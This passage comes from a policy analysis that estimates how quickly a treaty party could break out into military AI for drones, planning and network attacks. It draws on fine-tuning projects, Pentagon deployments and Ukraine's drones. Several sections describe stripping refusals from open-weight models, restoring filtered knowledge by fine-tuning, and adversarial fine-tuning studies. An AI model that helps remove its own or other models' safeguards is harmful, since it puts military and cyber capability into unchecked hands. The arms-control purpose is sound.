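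A party could exploit the same ambiguity by fielding just under the permitted number of drones and keeping others in storage without the prohibited software, or leaving them with the manufacturer until it needed them. A count of fielded units would not include these extra drones.

Counting works even less well for planning and network attacks, because a party can copy software in minutes. Inspectors could count trained staffs or cyber units instead, but they would also have to find out what software those people were using.

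### How the end point changes the answer

For a drone programme, the choice of end point could move the estimate from days to years. If a country already has a civilian recognition model and a set of labelled military images, further training might raise the model to the agreed score within days. Putting it on a few drones and showing that it works outdoors could take months. Equipping a large force could take years, judging by the US Replicator programme, which had delivered only hundreds of drones after about a year and a half. Much of that time presumably went into buying drones, so a country that already had thousands would move faster.

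An early end point gives other governments more warning, which is one reason the Iran estimate stopped at fissile material. But if the end point is too early, every country with a strong AI industry will have a breakout time close to zero, and the estimate will not help negotiators compare different sets of limits. If the end point is too late, a party could hold everything except the last batch of drones and still appear to be years away.

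The best end point probably differs by domain. For network attacks, success on a realistic cyber range makes sense because little work remains after that. For planning, a staff exercise is better than a written test, which leaves out too much. For drones, a set number of fielded units best reflects the military danger, provided inspectors also count stored drones and open orders.

### What the inventory must hold

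The starting position is everything relevant that a party has when the breakout period begins. Lonergan lists algorithms, data and computing power as the components of advanced AI. An estimate for military AI also has to include people and equipment.

The inventory should start with model weights, the trained parameters that determine how a model behaves. It should cover models held by companies as well as by the armed forces, including models with no obvious military use. Barnett and Scher point out that breakout times may be very short, even with limited computing power, if a country has AI that can automate AI research. They suggest that countries might have to delete such systems, but expect the deletion to be hard to verify. Weights are computer files, so a party could keep a copy on a drive hidden from inspectors.

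Chips are easier to count, but analysts also need to know how much additional chips would speed up the work. For centrifuges, they could calculate this using separative work. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for frontier research only doubles its speed. On that assumption, a country whose chip stock doubled every six months would have 16 times as many chips after two years but would do research only four times as fast. Nobody has established the equivalent figure for adapting a model to a military task.

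Military data includes labelled battlefield images, records of exercises and details of the networks a party might attack. Some of it takes a lot of labour to produce. Li and colleagues started from public databases but still needed three to five hours to check and annotate each WARBENCH scenario, or roughly 400 to 700 hours for the full set. A party with large archives of annotated data has already done much of this work.

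That work depends on skilled staff, so the inventory has to record how many engineers and military specialists could move to a breakout project. Job titles alone would not show this, because a company's engineers can change projects without changing employer.

Platforms and sensors are the drones, cameras, radios and onboard processors that turn a model's output into military action. They matter most for drone operations and hardly at all for network attacks. The inventory should include equipment on order, as Replicator shows.

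Governments may resist giving inspectors all this information. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the objection that transparency can expose military weaknesses to an adversary, and a full list of a country's battlefield data could do that. They suggest that parties agree in advance which weights, code, data and logs inspectors may see, with protections for the rest. Withholding more information widens the range of possible breakout times.

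### Why tests understate the starting position

Inspectors also need to know how good a party's existing models are. A test can overstate a model's readiness for the field, as WARBENCH shows, while understating what the model could do with better support. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about one testing configuration unless it describes how the testers drew those capabilities out. Models that fail without software tools often succeed with them.

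A model's test score also depends on how much computing power it may use during the test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* varied the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent could use on each hacking task. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks of about 14 hours. If a model's score is still rising when the test stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound.

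More training raises scores further. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) improved a hacking agent's performance on one test by more than 40% with eight hours of processing on an H100 chip, as reported in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. At least one AI developer treats any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" in its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

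This error makes breakout time look too long, because the party starts closer to the end point than inspectors think. Inspectors can reduce the error by giving the model good tools, training it further and raising the token budget until the score levels off. They cannot eliminate it, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that nobody can currently put an upper limit on what an AI system can do. An estimate should therefore allow for a starting position somewhat better than the tests show.

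The allowance should probably be largest for network attacks. AISI found that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code to see whether an attack succeeds. On a healthcare test, every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget. A planning tool gets little such feedback, because nobody knows whether a plan works until someone tries it.

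### The floor set by open-weight models

A complete inventory of a party's own models would still leave out the open-weight models it could download. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and neither the developer nor a treaty can withdraw the model once it is public. Every party's starting position therefore includes the best open-weight model already released, whatever the party declares.

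In cyber, this floor is already high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The strongest, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

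The floor for planning is lower but still substantial. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, averaged about 0.71 across the WARBENCH scenarios with complete information, compared with 0.84 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A treaty can still limit the other items in the inventory. A downloaded model does not come with drones, classified data or trained units, so a drone cap could preserve a long breakout time even if every party had an excellent recognition model. Those items matter much less for network attacks, so the longest breakout time a treaty could secure for that capability may be little more than the time a competent team needs to turn the best open model into a working attack system.

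## Timing the adaptation of a civilian model

A team that starts from a downloaded model has to adapt it until it performs a military task to the required standard. Three recent projects adapted small open-weight models to military language and doctrine, and their reports give a fair idea of the effort. The computing for a single model took hours or days. Preparing the data and getting the training to work took longer, probably weeks or a few months.

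In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes of the People's Liberation Army, described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had built by adapting an early Llama model.

### Training time

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. A team in South Korea from two universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, which paid for most of the project, adapted Qwen3-8B-Base, a Chinese open-weight model with eight billion parameters. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Mistral 7B that a French team from the telecommunications company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France adapted for a competition using documents from the defence ministry. The American company EdgeRunner AI adapted gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to make a military assistant that could run on a laptop without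 a network connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares that assistant with GPT-5, which was then one of the strongest models available.

| Project | Base model | Defence training data | Computing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 107 million tokens of documents; 255,000 questions and answers | 166 chip-hours on B200 chips | Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 72% to 86% |
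| Rousseau and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 60 million tokens of documents and press articles; about 121,000 example tasks | 30 kWh on H200 chips | Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 57.5% to 65.6% |
| FitzGerald and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites | More than 40 full training runs | Significantly worse than GPT-5 in 2 of 12 comparisons |

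The South Korean team needed about 73 hours in all, using two or three of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are more powerful successors to the H100. The first stage, continual pretraining, took two hours. In this stage the model went on learning from ordinary text, here US military doctrine and other public government documents. The team then spent about 51 hours training the model on questions and answers, mixed with general examples so that it would keep its other abilities. In the last 20 hours, the team trained the model to favour better answers over worse ones.

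About half of the improvement came in the first two hours. On the team's own test, the average score for written answers rose from 56 to 61 out of 100 after continual pretraining and reached 64.5 at the end. GPT-5 scored 72. A party in a hurry could therefore stop early and accept a somewhat weaker model.

It could also skip the training. Park and colleagues gave the standard version of Qwen3-8B a search tool that looked up relevant military documents before each answer. The model's score for written answers rose from 55 to 60, and its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 77% to 81%. The main drawback was that each answer took about four seconds instead of less than half a second.

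The French team reported energy use instead of hours. Training its most extensively adapted model took about 30 kWh on a cluster of eight H200 chips. If each chip drew its full rated power of 700 watts, the cluster would use that much in about five and a half hours. The conversion is rough, but it suggests the training took less than a day.

EdgeRunner's experiments also show that a little training can be enough. The company trained its final model on ten passes through the data, but a test version trained on only one pass made about as many errors on all four military tests, within the margin of uncertainty.

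### Data preparation and failed attempts

Chip-hours leave out much of the work. Before training, the South Korean team had to collect 8,119 official documents and about 89,000 news articles, convert the documents into clean text, remove duplicates and filter out the least useful passages. It also used other AI models to write the 255,000 questions and answers.

The French team used OpenAI models to generate its training examples. Rousseau and colleagues estimate that this consumed about 59 kWh, roughly twice as much energy as the training. But people would have needed years to write that many examples by hand.

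Teams also lose time to mistakes. After continual pretraining, the first French models never stopped writing because a fault in a software library had left out the end-of-document marker. A later version wrote poor summaries, averaging 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the original Mistral model. Adding about 5,900 general examples in French raised the average to 3.7. In one EdgeRunner run, poorly chosen settings changed the model too much at each training step, and it made about six times as many errors on infantry questions as the final version.

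The dates in these reports give a rough upper limit on how long all of this takes:

- OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 and EdgeRunner published its results in October, so the company did its training runs and tests in less than three months. It may already have had much of the data.
- The French team wrote most of its examples with a version of an OpenAI model dated 14 April 2025 and published in July, again within about three months.
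- The South Korean team lists its online sources as they stood on 17 March 2026 and published in September, about six months later.

These periods include testing the models and writing the papers, which a government in a hurry could shorten or skip. A government working in secret might need longer, especially if it could not use foreign AI services to prepare its data. For an estimate of breakout time, one to three months seems a reasonable allowance for a competent team that must prepare most of its own data, though a team with the data and software ready might need only a few days.

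### What the tests leave out

All three projects mainly tested whether a model could answer questions about military documents or summarise them. An officer might find such a model useful, but a high score on these tests does not show that it can produce a workable plan, recognise a vehicle or break into a network.

The South Korean test also covers only public sources, which are in English and mostly American. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it provides little evidence of how well the model handles classified procedures or other countries' doctrine. They wrote the test questions the same way as the training questions, though from passages held out of training. This similarity probably made the test easier for the adapted model than questions from a working headquarters would be.

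The French team warns of this problem in its own results. On 30 defence questions that the competition's organisers supplied, its most extensively adapted model scored 53%, compared with 43% for the original, a difference of three questions.

EdgeRunner's claim that its model matches GPT-5 on military tasks is stronger than the evidence supports. The company compared the models on four tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Its model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no statistically significant difference, but some of the tests were too small to detect even a large one. On the 142-question cyber test at medium effort, for example, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and the difference was still not statistically significant.

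Comparing the model with GPT-5 also does not show how much the fine-tuning helped, because the original gpt-oss-20b may already have done well on these tests. EdgeRunner, which sells the system, keeps the test questions secret for national security reasons, so outsiders cannot easily check the results. It offers to let US military personnel and civil servants audit them.

The three projects are therefore most useful for estimating how long it takes to add military knowledge to a language model, which is a plausible first step towards a planning tool. They are much less useful for estimating how long it takes to develop target recognition for drones, because an image model learns from labelled pictures. Anyone can download American field manuals, but pictures of a rival's vehicles in bad weather, under camouflage and from a drone's angle are much harder to get.

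### Models that need almost no adaptation

A general-purpose model may be good enough for some military tasks as it is. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) tried Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on the now-old GPT-4 Turbo, on office work that a military staff might give it. Without any military fine-tuning, it summarised a handbook and a mission report well. They conclude that armed forces could use commercial models directly for summarising and drafting text. They were less convinced by more ambitious uses, such as real-time awareness of a battle, and they worried about inconsistent answers and about sending sensitive material to a cloud service.

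Network attacks are a more serious case. In December 2026, two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over AISI's hardest practice network without human help. AISI reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a treaty used success on that network as its end point, a party that already held either model would have an adaptation time close to zero.

The test conditions favoured the models. Safeguards were disabled, no one was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A well-defended real network would be harder to attack. But AISI had hardened the practice network, and both models had to do original security research to succeed.

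A government that holds a model's weights can quickly remove the model's trained refusals. Getting a strong enough model may take longer, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber capability. A party without its own frontier model might therefore wait months for a suitable release and then need very little time to adapt it. Most of its breakout time would be that wait, which is much longer than the fine-tuning but much shorter than the time needed to build a model.

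### Why so little work remains

Adaptation is quick because the original developer has already done nearly all of the computing. This happens during pretraining, when a model learns general language, facts and skills from an enormous amount of text. A common rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations in training at:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model learns from. An experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, gives both figures for the same type of model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and later fine-tuned them on 305 million:

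Pretraining: 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The fine-tuning took about 1/1,800 of the computation. That is about 1/800 of the 10²² operations that the superintelligence treaty's drafters so far consider harmless.

In this example, pretraining accounts for more than 99.9% of the computing. Starting from a pretrained model is a little like starting from uranium enriched to 20%, with about 90% of the work towards weapons-grade material already done.

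Breakout is harder to control by treaty for AI than for uranium, for two reasons. Iran had to enrich its own uranium, while a party that downloads an open-weight model benefits from pretraining that someone else did. The nuclear deal could also require Iran to dilute its enriched uranium or send it abroad, but nobody can take back a downloaded model.

The other difference, which may help the treaty, is that more enrichment will reliably turn 20% enriched uranium into weapons-grade uranium, but more fine-tuning may never bring a weak model to the end point. The share of computing already done therefore indicates how much more computing the next attempt will need, but not whether it will succeed.

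### Slowing adaptation down

Developers can try to slow adaptation by leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this by removing documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons, then training models from scratch. Their strictest version removed 8% to 9% of the training documents. They tested the models on related but fairly harmless questions. On the harder of two tests, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the score expected from guessing. General abilities hardly changed.

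The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the same subjects. Each attempt ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the model's parameters, and took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

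This experiment gives a minimum of about 34 chip-hours, because the team stopped before it had fully restored the knowledge. That is a very short delay in computing terms. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many and that anyone who can run 100 could run thousands more. They think the real obstacle may be getting good data. The text they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, including its tests, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering adds the time that experts need to collect and check data, which could be weeks or months.

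Even without more computing, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it with the question. A second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination the team tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The South Korean search tool showed that looking up documents can replace a good part of the training in the military field too.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of the model that EdgeRunner used, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning it for biology and hacking. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded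 when it succeeds. They also let the model search the web for the biology tasks, and trained it on competition puzzles for hacking.

The fine-tuned model improved on many biology tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer, but overall it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model already in use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" level in either field. OpenAI uses that level for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

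If the end point had been OpenAI's "High" level, this attacker would not have reached it by fine-tuning that model, even with a large budget. Wei and colleagues improved a hacking agent at much lower cost, but the two results are compatible, since a large improvement on one test may still leave a model well short of a demanding end point.

OpenAI's result warrants caution because the company wanted to release the model, and the study contributed to its decision to do so. Other teams might also find better methods. The result applies to a model from 2025, and AISI's test in December 2026 shows how far general-purpose models have advanced since then. An estimate that assumes fine-tuning will fail would need revision with every stronger base model.

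The study also does not show that milder filtering helps. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of material in several biology datasets before pretraining gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but was trained on the full amount, and found no clear difference in biology. Developers may have to remove nearly all the relevant text to get the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

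Some of these findings apply more directly to narrow military AI than others. OpenAI's study covers hacking, but the filtering experiment covers only biology. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small part of the training data, but not for broad tendencies such as producing toxic text.

Network attacks fit that description poorly. An attacker needs to understand programming, operating systems and common faults, and so does anyone who writes or defends software. Removing all of that knowledge would make a model much less useful to its civilian customers.

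Military doctrine is easier to separate from other text, but a party could add it back with little effort. The South Korean team found more than 8,000 suitable documents on public websites and trained its model on them in only two hours. A military could also use its own manuals, plans and exercise records.

Filtering might work best for target recognition, because labelled pictures of military vehicles are a small and distinct part of an image model's potential training data. However, neither study tested image models, and an army that has flown drones for years may already have the pictures it needs. Filtering might add days to such an army's adaptation, while a party that had to collect and label pictures from scratch might need months.

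## Timing the fielding and adding up the total

After a team has adapted a model, the armed forces still have to field it. Engineers connect the model to military networks and, for a weapon, to the weapon's cameras, radios and controls. Testers check that the whole system works and that an enemy cannot easily break into it. Factories may have to build equipment, and units have to learn to use the system. To estimate breakout time, analysts need a duration for each step and a way to combine the durations, because some steps can run in parallel while others have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

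### Integration, approval and training

Project Maven shows how long integration can take when a military starts from nothing. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into the Maven Smart System, which US forces now use to coordinate their targeting. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, described this to Congress as a seven-year journey. The engineers were right that a model could scan video and alert analysts. But the analysts worked with slides and eight unconnected screens, and even a very good model was little use to them until engineers joined the units, studied how they worked and built tools to fit.

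A breakout today would probably take less than seven years, because Maven's engineers were learning all this for the first time. Changing a finished system is much faster. Stanley reports that during the 2026 war against Iran, Maven teams met commanders' requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

New software also needs an authority to operate, the formal permission to run on a military network. Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in the US armed forces. Stanley has said it can take as long as two years, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Courtney adds that the Army needs a separate assessment for each setting, so permission to run a model on an office network does not cover a device in the field. Government testers must also use data the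 contractor did not train on. If another service labelled that data differently, they must reformat it first.

Contracting can add to the delay, although Stanley's office has cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days.

Training time depends on the tool. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026, but only a little over 30,000 people had received training, presumably because most people can use a chatbot without a course. A drone unit has much more to learn because it has to practise flying, repairing and commanding its aircraft in the field.

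### The 30-day target and what the Pentagon achieved

Secretary Pete Hegseth set a much faster pace in a January 2026 memorandum for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department (US Department of War, 2026). He told the department's AI office to make arrangements with AI companies that would let it deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. The memorandum lists approvals, testing, contracting, hiring and data sharing as possible obstacles. It also sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by law.

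The 30 days are a target, and Courtney concludes that the existing approval processes cannot meet it.

In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement gives no dates, so it does not show that deployment was rapid. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of the companies were still finalising the details and that the Pentagon had not specified when the models would be available.

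The Pentagon's completed deployments took months. Work on a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that it became available at the end of August, more than six months after work began. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon had agreed in about December 2025 to add, arrived on the same day as ChatGPT. Both were for unclassified work.

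Much of the effort went into security. A former defence official told Nextgov that staff had to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, and compile the data the model would use. One agency built the separate environment while another looked for ways that attackers could break in or the model could escape. The department may field later versions faster because it will not have to build the environment again.

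Replacing a model inside a working system also seems to be faster. In early 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's models from national security systems. Just over six months later, a senior official said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official added that the Maven work had moved "months ago", so that move probably took about four months or less.

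A fielded model can also be less useful than the commercial original. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. Analysts should therefore check whether the version a military can run still reaches the treaty's end point.

These examples are most relevant to planning tools. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI considers ChatGPT poorly suited to combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power.

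The official approval times come from a government that was mostly following its own rules. A government that had decided to break out could skip much of the paperwork, though it would still have to make the software work with its data and equipment. Analysts estimating breakout time should therefore treat the official times as an upper figure and ask how much of the work is technically necessary.

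### Target recognition in Ukraine

Ukraine provides better evidence of how quickly a military can field AI when it urgently needs to. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that AI guidance for a drone's final approach was still unworkable on small, cheap drones in February 2024. By late 2024, Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to help drones reach their targets without a pilot, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The technology therefore seems to have gone from unworkable on cheap drones to some use in combat in less than a year.

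Wide use took longer. In the Breaking Defense article, an analyst estimated that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, up from 0.5%. That would have meant about a million drones, though Ukraine had published no target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard says both sides have the capability but do not use it widely, and expects adoption to increase over the following 18 months.

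The first step was fast partly because the task was narrow. According to Forces News, a person flies the drone most of the way, and the AI takes over for roughly the last 500 metres. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains that models for specific, predictable tasks need less processing power and memory, which makes them easier to put on drones. Ukrainian companies also sell the software separately from the drone. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the same software can work on various types of drone, so engineers don't have to start again with each one.

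Other countries might be slower because they lack Ukraine's drone industry and cannot test a new system in combat within days. But they could now copy methods that Ukrainian engineers had to work out for themselves.

AI-flown combat aircraft have taken much longer. In August 2020 an AI pilot won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced human pilot in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. AI first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022, and flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Moving from simulated dogfights to a demonstration in the air took three years, and the X-62A carried safety pilots and is a test aircraft rather than one in service. Part of the difference is probably that many Ukrainian drones cost less than $1,000, so engineers can crash them and try again, which they cannot do with a fighter.

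### The critical path

Adding up all the durations would give too long an estimate, because different teams can work at the same time. Analysts can instead use the critical-path method, which engineers use to schedule construction projects. They list the steps, give each a duration and note which others it has to wait for. The finishing time of each step is then:

finish = own duration + latest finish among the steps it waits for

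The total is the time at which the last step finishes. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must be done in order, and only a change to that chain can change the total.

A government may have several ways to reach the end point, such as building drones or buying them. Each route has its own critical path, and the breakout time is the total for the fastest route.

Suppose a country wants to equip 10,000 drones with target recognition and already has the drones. One team adapts a model using pictures it already has, while others collect new footage from the drones' cameras. Engineers can integrate and test the system only once they have both the model and the footage. Units then train with the system.

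| Step | Duration (weeks) | Waits for | Finishes (week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model | 3 | Nothing | 3 |
| Collecting data | 8 | Nothing | 8 |
| Integration and testing | 6 | Model and data | 14 |
| Unit training | 4 | Integration | 18 |

The total is 8 + 6 + 4 = 18 weeks. The three weeks of adaptation do not add to the total because the engineers are still waiting for data when the model is ready.

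If a better base model halved the adaptation time, the total would still be 18 weeks. Adaptation could also take five weeks longer without increasing the total. A treaty rule that lengthened fine-tuning from three weeks to seven would therefore not change this country's breakout time.

Faster data collection would shorten the total, but only up to a point. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that Ukraine is letting up to 12 British defence companies train models on five million frames of combat footage inside a protected system. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, describes a similar plan by Enabled Intelligence. If the country in the example had suitable footage from the start, it would save five weeks rather than eight, because the engineers would have to wait three weeks for the model.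 The total would be 3 + 6 + 4 = 13 weeks, and faster adaptation would then shorten it.

### When the drones have to be built

If the country has no drones in stock and can build 1,000 a month, it needs at least ten months, or about 43 weeks, to build 10,000. That assumes the factory starts on the first day and all other work happens during production. If the drones need a new onboard processor and production cannot start until integration finishes in week 14, the total rises to a little over 13 months.

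The minimum production time is easy to calculate:

months = (drones needed − drones in stock) / drones built per month

With 4,000 drones in stock, the country would need six months to build the rest. If it had none and analysts knew only that the factory could build 800 to 1,500 a month, they would estimate that production would take 6.7 to 12.5 months. Better information about the software would not narrow that range.

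The country might also have a faster route. Suppose it could buy 10,000 surveying drones from civilian owners in six weeks, but needed ten weeks to integrate the software because the drones came in many types. Buying them would overlap with the eight weeks of data collection, so the total would be 8 + 10 + 4 = 22 weeks. A government in a hurry would choose this route, so the breakout time would be 22 weeks even though the factory needs ten months. If analysts overlook a route faster than any on their list, their estimate will be too long.

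Real production rates vary widely. Ukraine builds about 300 long-range drones a day and plans to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At the present rate it could build 10,000 in about five weeks, less time than data collection takes in the example. The US Replicator programme, by contrast, had fielded only hundreds of drones by summer 2025, about two years after the Pentagon announced it. The same treaty could therefore leave one party ten months from a large drone force and another only four, even if their models were equally good.

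### A range for network attack

Analysts will rarely know exactly how long a step takes, so they should give each step a range. The ranges for the other two domains are also illustrative, though some of their limits come from the evidence above.

For network attack, suppose the end point is taking over a realistic practice network, and the party already has a model about as capable as those that took over AISI's hardest range. The party might then need zero to two weeks to adapt the model, one to four weeks to connect it to hacking tools and secure computers, and one to two weeks to set up and run the test. These steps follow one another, so the total is two to eight weeks. Connecting the model to tools and computers accounts for half of the six-week gap between the low and high totals.

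Real agencies may need relatively little time to field a model. Breaking Defense mentioned in May 2026 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, which has significant cyber capabilities, before the public could use it. An intelligence agency with its own computers and hackers may have very little left to integrate, though the NSA could have been using the model for defence.

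A party without such a model would first have to get one. If closed models had only just reached the end point, and open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, the party would wait about 17 to 30 weeks for an open-weight model, bringing the total to 19 to 38 weeks. Stealing the weights or buying access might be much faster, so this range is an upper bound for a party that could do either.

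### A range for planning assistance

For planning, suppose the end point is a staff exercise in which the AI produces usable plans. The party adapts a model while other staff prepare military data and connect it to the system. Once the system has security approval, staff train on it and then hold the exercise.

| Step | Shortest (weeks) | Longest (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model | 1 | 13 |
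| Preparing and connecting data | 6 | 20 |
| Security approval | 4 | 26 |
| Staff training and exercise | 4 | 8 |
| **Total** | **14** | **54** |

Adaptation does not affect either total, because the data takes longer in both cases. The shortest figure for approval assumes the party completes it in about 30 days, which is Hegseth's target, and the longest is the six months Courtney describes.

The shortest and longest estimates of the total differ by 40 weeks. Approval accounts for 22 of those weeks, data for 14, and training and the exercise together for four. Analysts who want a better estimate should therefore start by finding out how quickly the party could approve new software in an emergency. If they learned that approval would never take more than four weeks, the total would range from 14 to 32 weeks.

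A military that already had a system like Maven would be closer to the end point because it would already have connected most of its data.

### How uncertainty carries into the total

Adding up all the shortest times and all the longest times gives the widest possible range. It is unlikely that every step will go as well or as badly as it can, so if the durations are independent, a narrower range is more realistic. Analysts can approximate it by squaring the spread of each step on the critical path, adding the squares and taking the square root:

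√(14² + 22² + 4²) ≈ 26 weeks

Centred on the middle of the planning range, this gives about 21 to 47 weeks instead of 14 to 54.

The narrower range could mislead because the durations may not be independent. Skilled engineers and strong political backing may speed up every step, and disorganisation may slow them all. The wider range is safer unless analysts have good reason to think the delays are unrelated. In the drone example, the total would be 9 weeks if every step took half as long as expected, and 36 weeks if every step took twice as long.

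Parallel steps cause a different error. Suppose two teams work side by side, and each is equally likely to need four weeks or eight, for an average of six. The next step cannot start until both have finished, and there is a three in four chance that at least one will take eight weeks, so the average wait is seven weeks. An analyst who uses only each step's average time will tend to underestimate how long projects with many parallel steps will take.

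Uncertainty about durations can also change which steps determine the total. In the drone example, adaptation normally has five weeks to spare. If it took six weeks and data collection took four, the engineers would be waiting for the model and the total would be 16 weeks. Analysts should therefore run the calculation with many combinations of durations and record both the total and how often each step is on the critical path.

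The step that sets the time differs by domain and by what a party starts with:

| Domain and starting position | Illustrative total | Step that sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack, with a strong model | 2 to 8 weeks | Connecting the model to tools and computers |
| Network attack, without one | 19 to 38 weeks | Waiting for a strong open-weight model |
| Planning assistance | 14 to 54 weeks | Security approval under normal rules; preparing data in a rush |
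| Target recognition, drones in stock | 9 to 36 weeks | Collecting data, followed by integration |
| Target recognition, drones to be built | At least 10 months at 1,000 a month | Production, unless the party can buy drones |

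## How long the breakout time must be: detection and response

Whether 18 weeks is a long enough breakout time for a drone force depends on how quickly other governments could discover the breakout and do something about it. A treaty gives enough warning only if:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Detection time runs from the start of the breakout until other governments have evidence they are willing to act on. Response time runs from then until their countermeasures take effect. The difference between the two sides is the warning margin:

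warning margin = breakout time − (detection time + response time)

Suppose monitors would take 10 weeks to discover a drone breakout and governments would take another 12 to respond. A party that needed 18 weeks would finish four weeks before the response took effect. A party that had to build its drones first, which would take 10 months (about 43 weeks), would leave governments a margin of 21 weeks.

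Governments need part of the response time to decide whether a violation matters. According to Gan, a 1989 US assessment of how to verify START, a treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, treated this decision as a separate task from collecting evidence and having countermeasures ready.

How much more time is needed depends on the response. A country that responds by building the same weapons needs its own full breakout time. If two rivals each need 18 weeks, and one discovers the other's breakout in week 10, it will have its own drone force in week 28, ten weeks after the violator. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) suggests responses that might be quicker, such as stricter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets, and wants the parties to agree on the consequences in advance. Researchers have studied detection more closely than response. In *How to Catch a GPU*, for example,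 Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how to find hidden AI chips but leave open what should happen afterwards.

### How the IAEA decides how often to inspect

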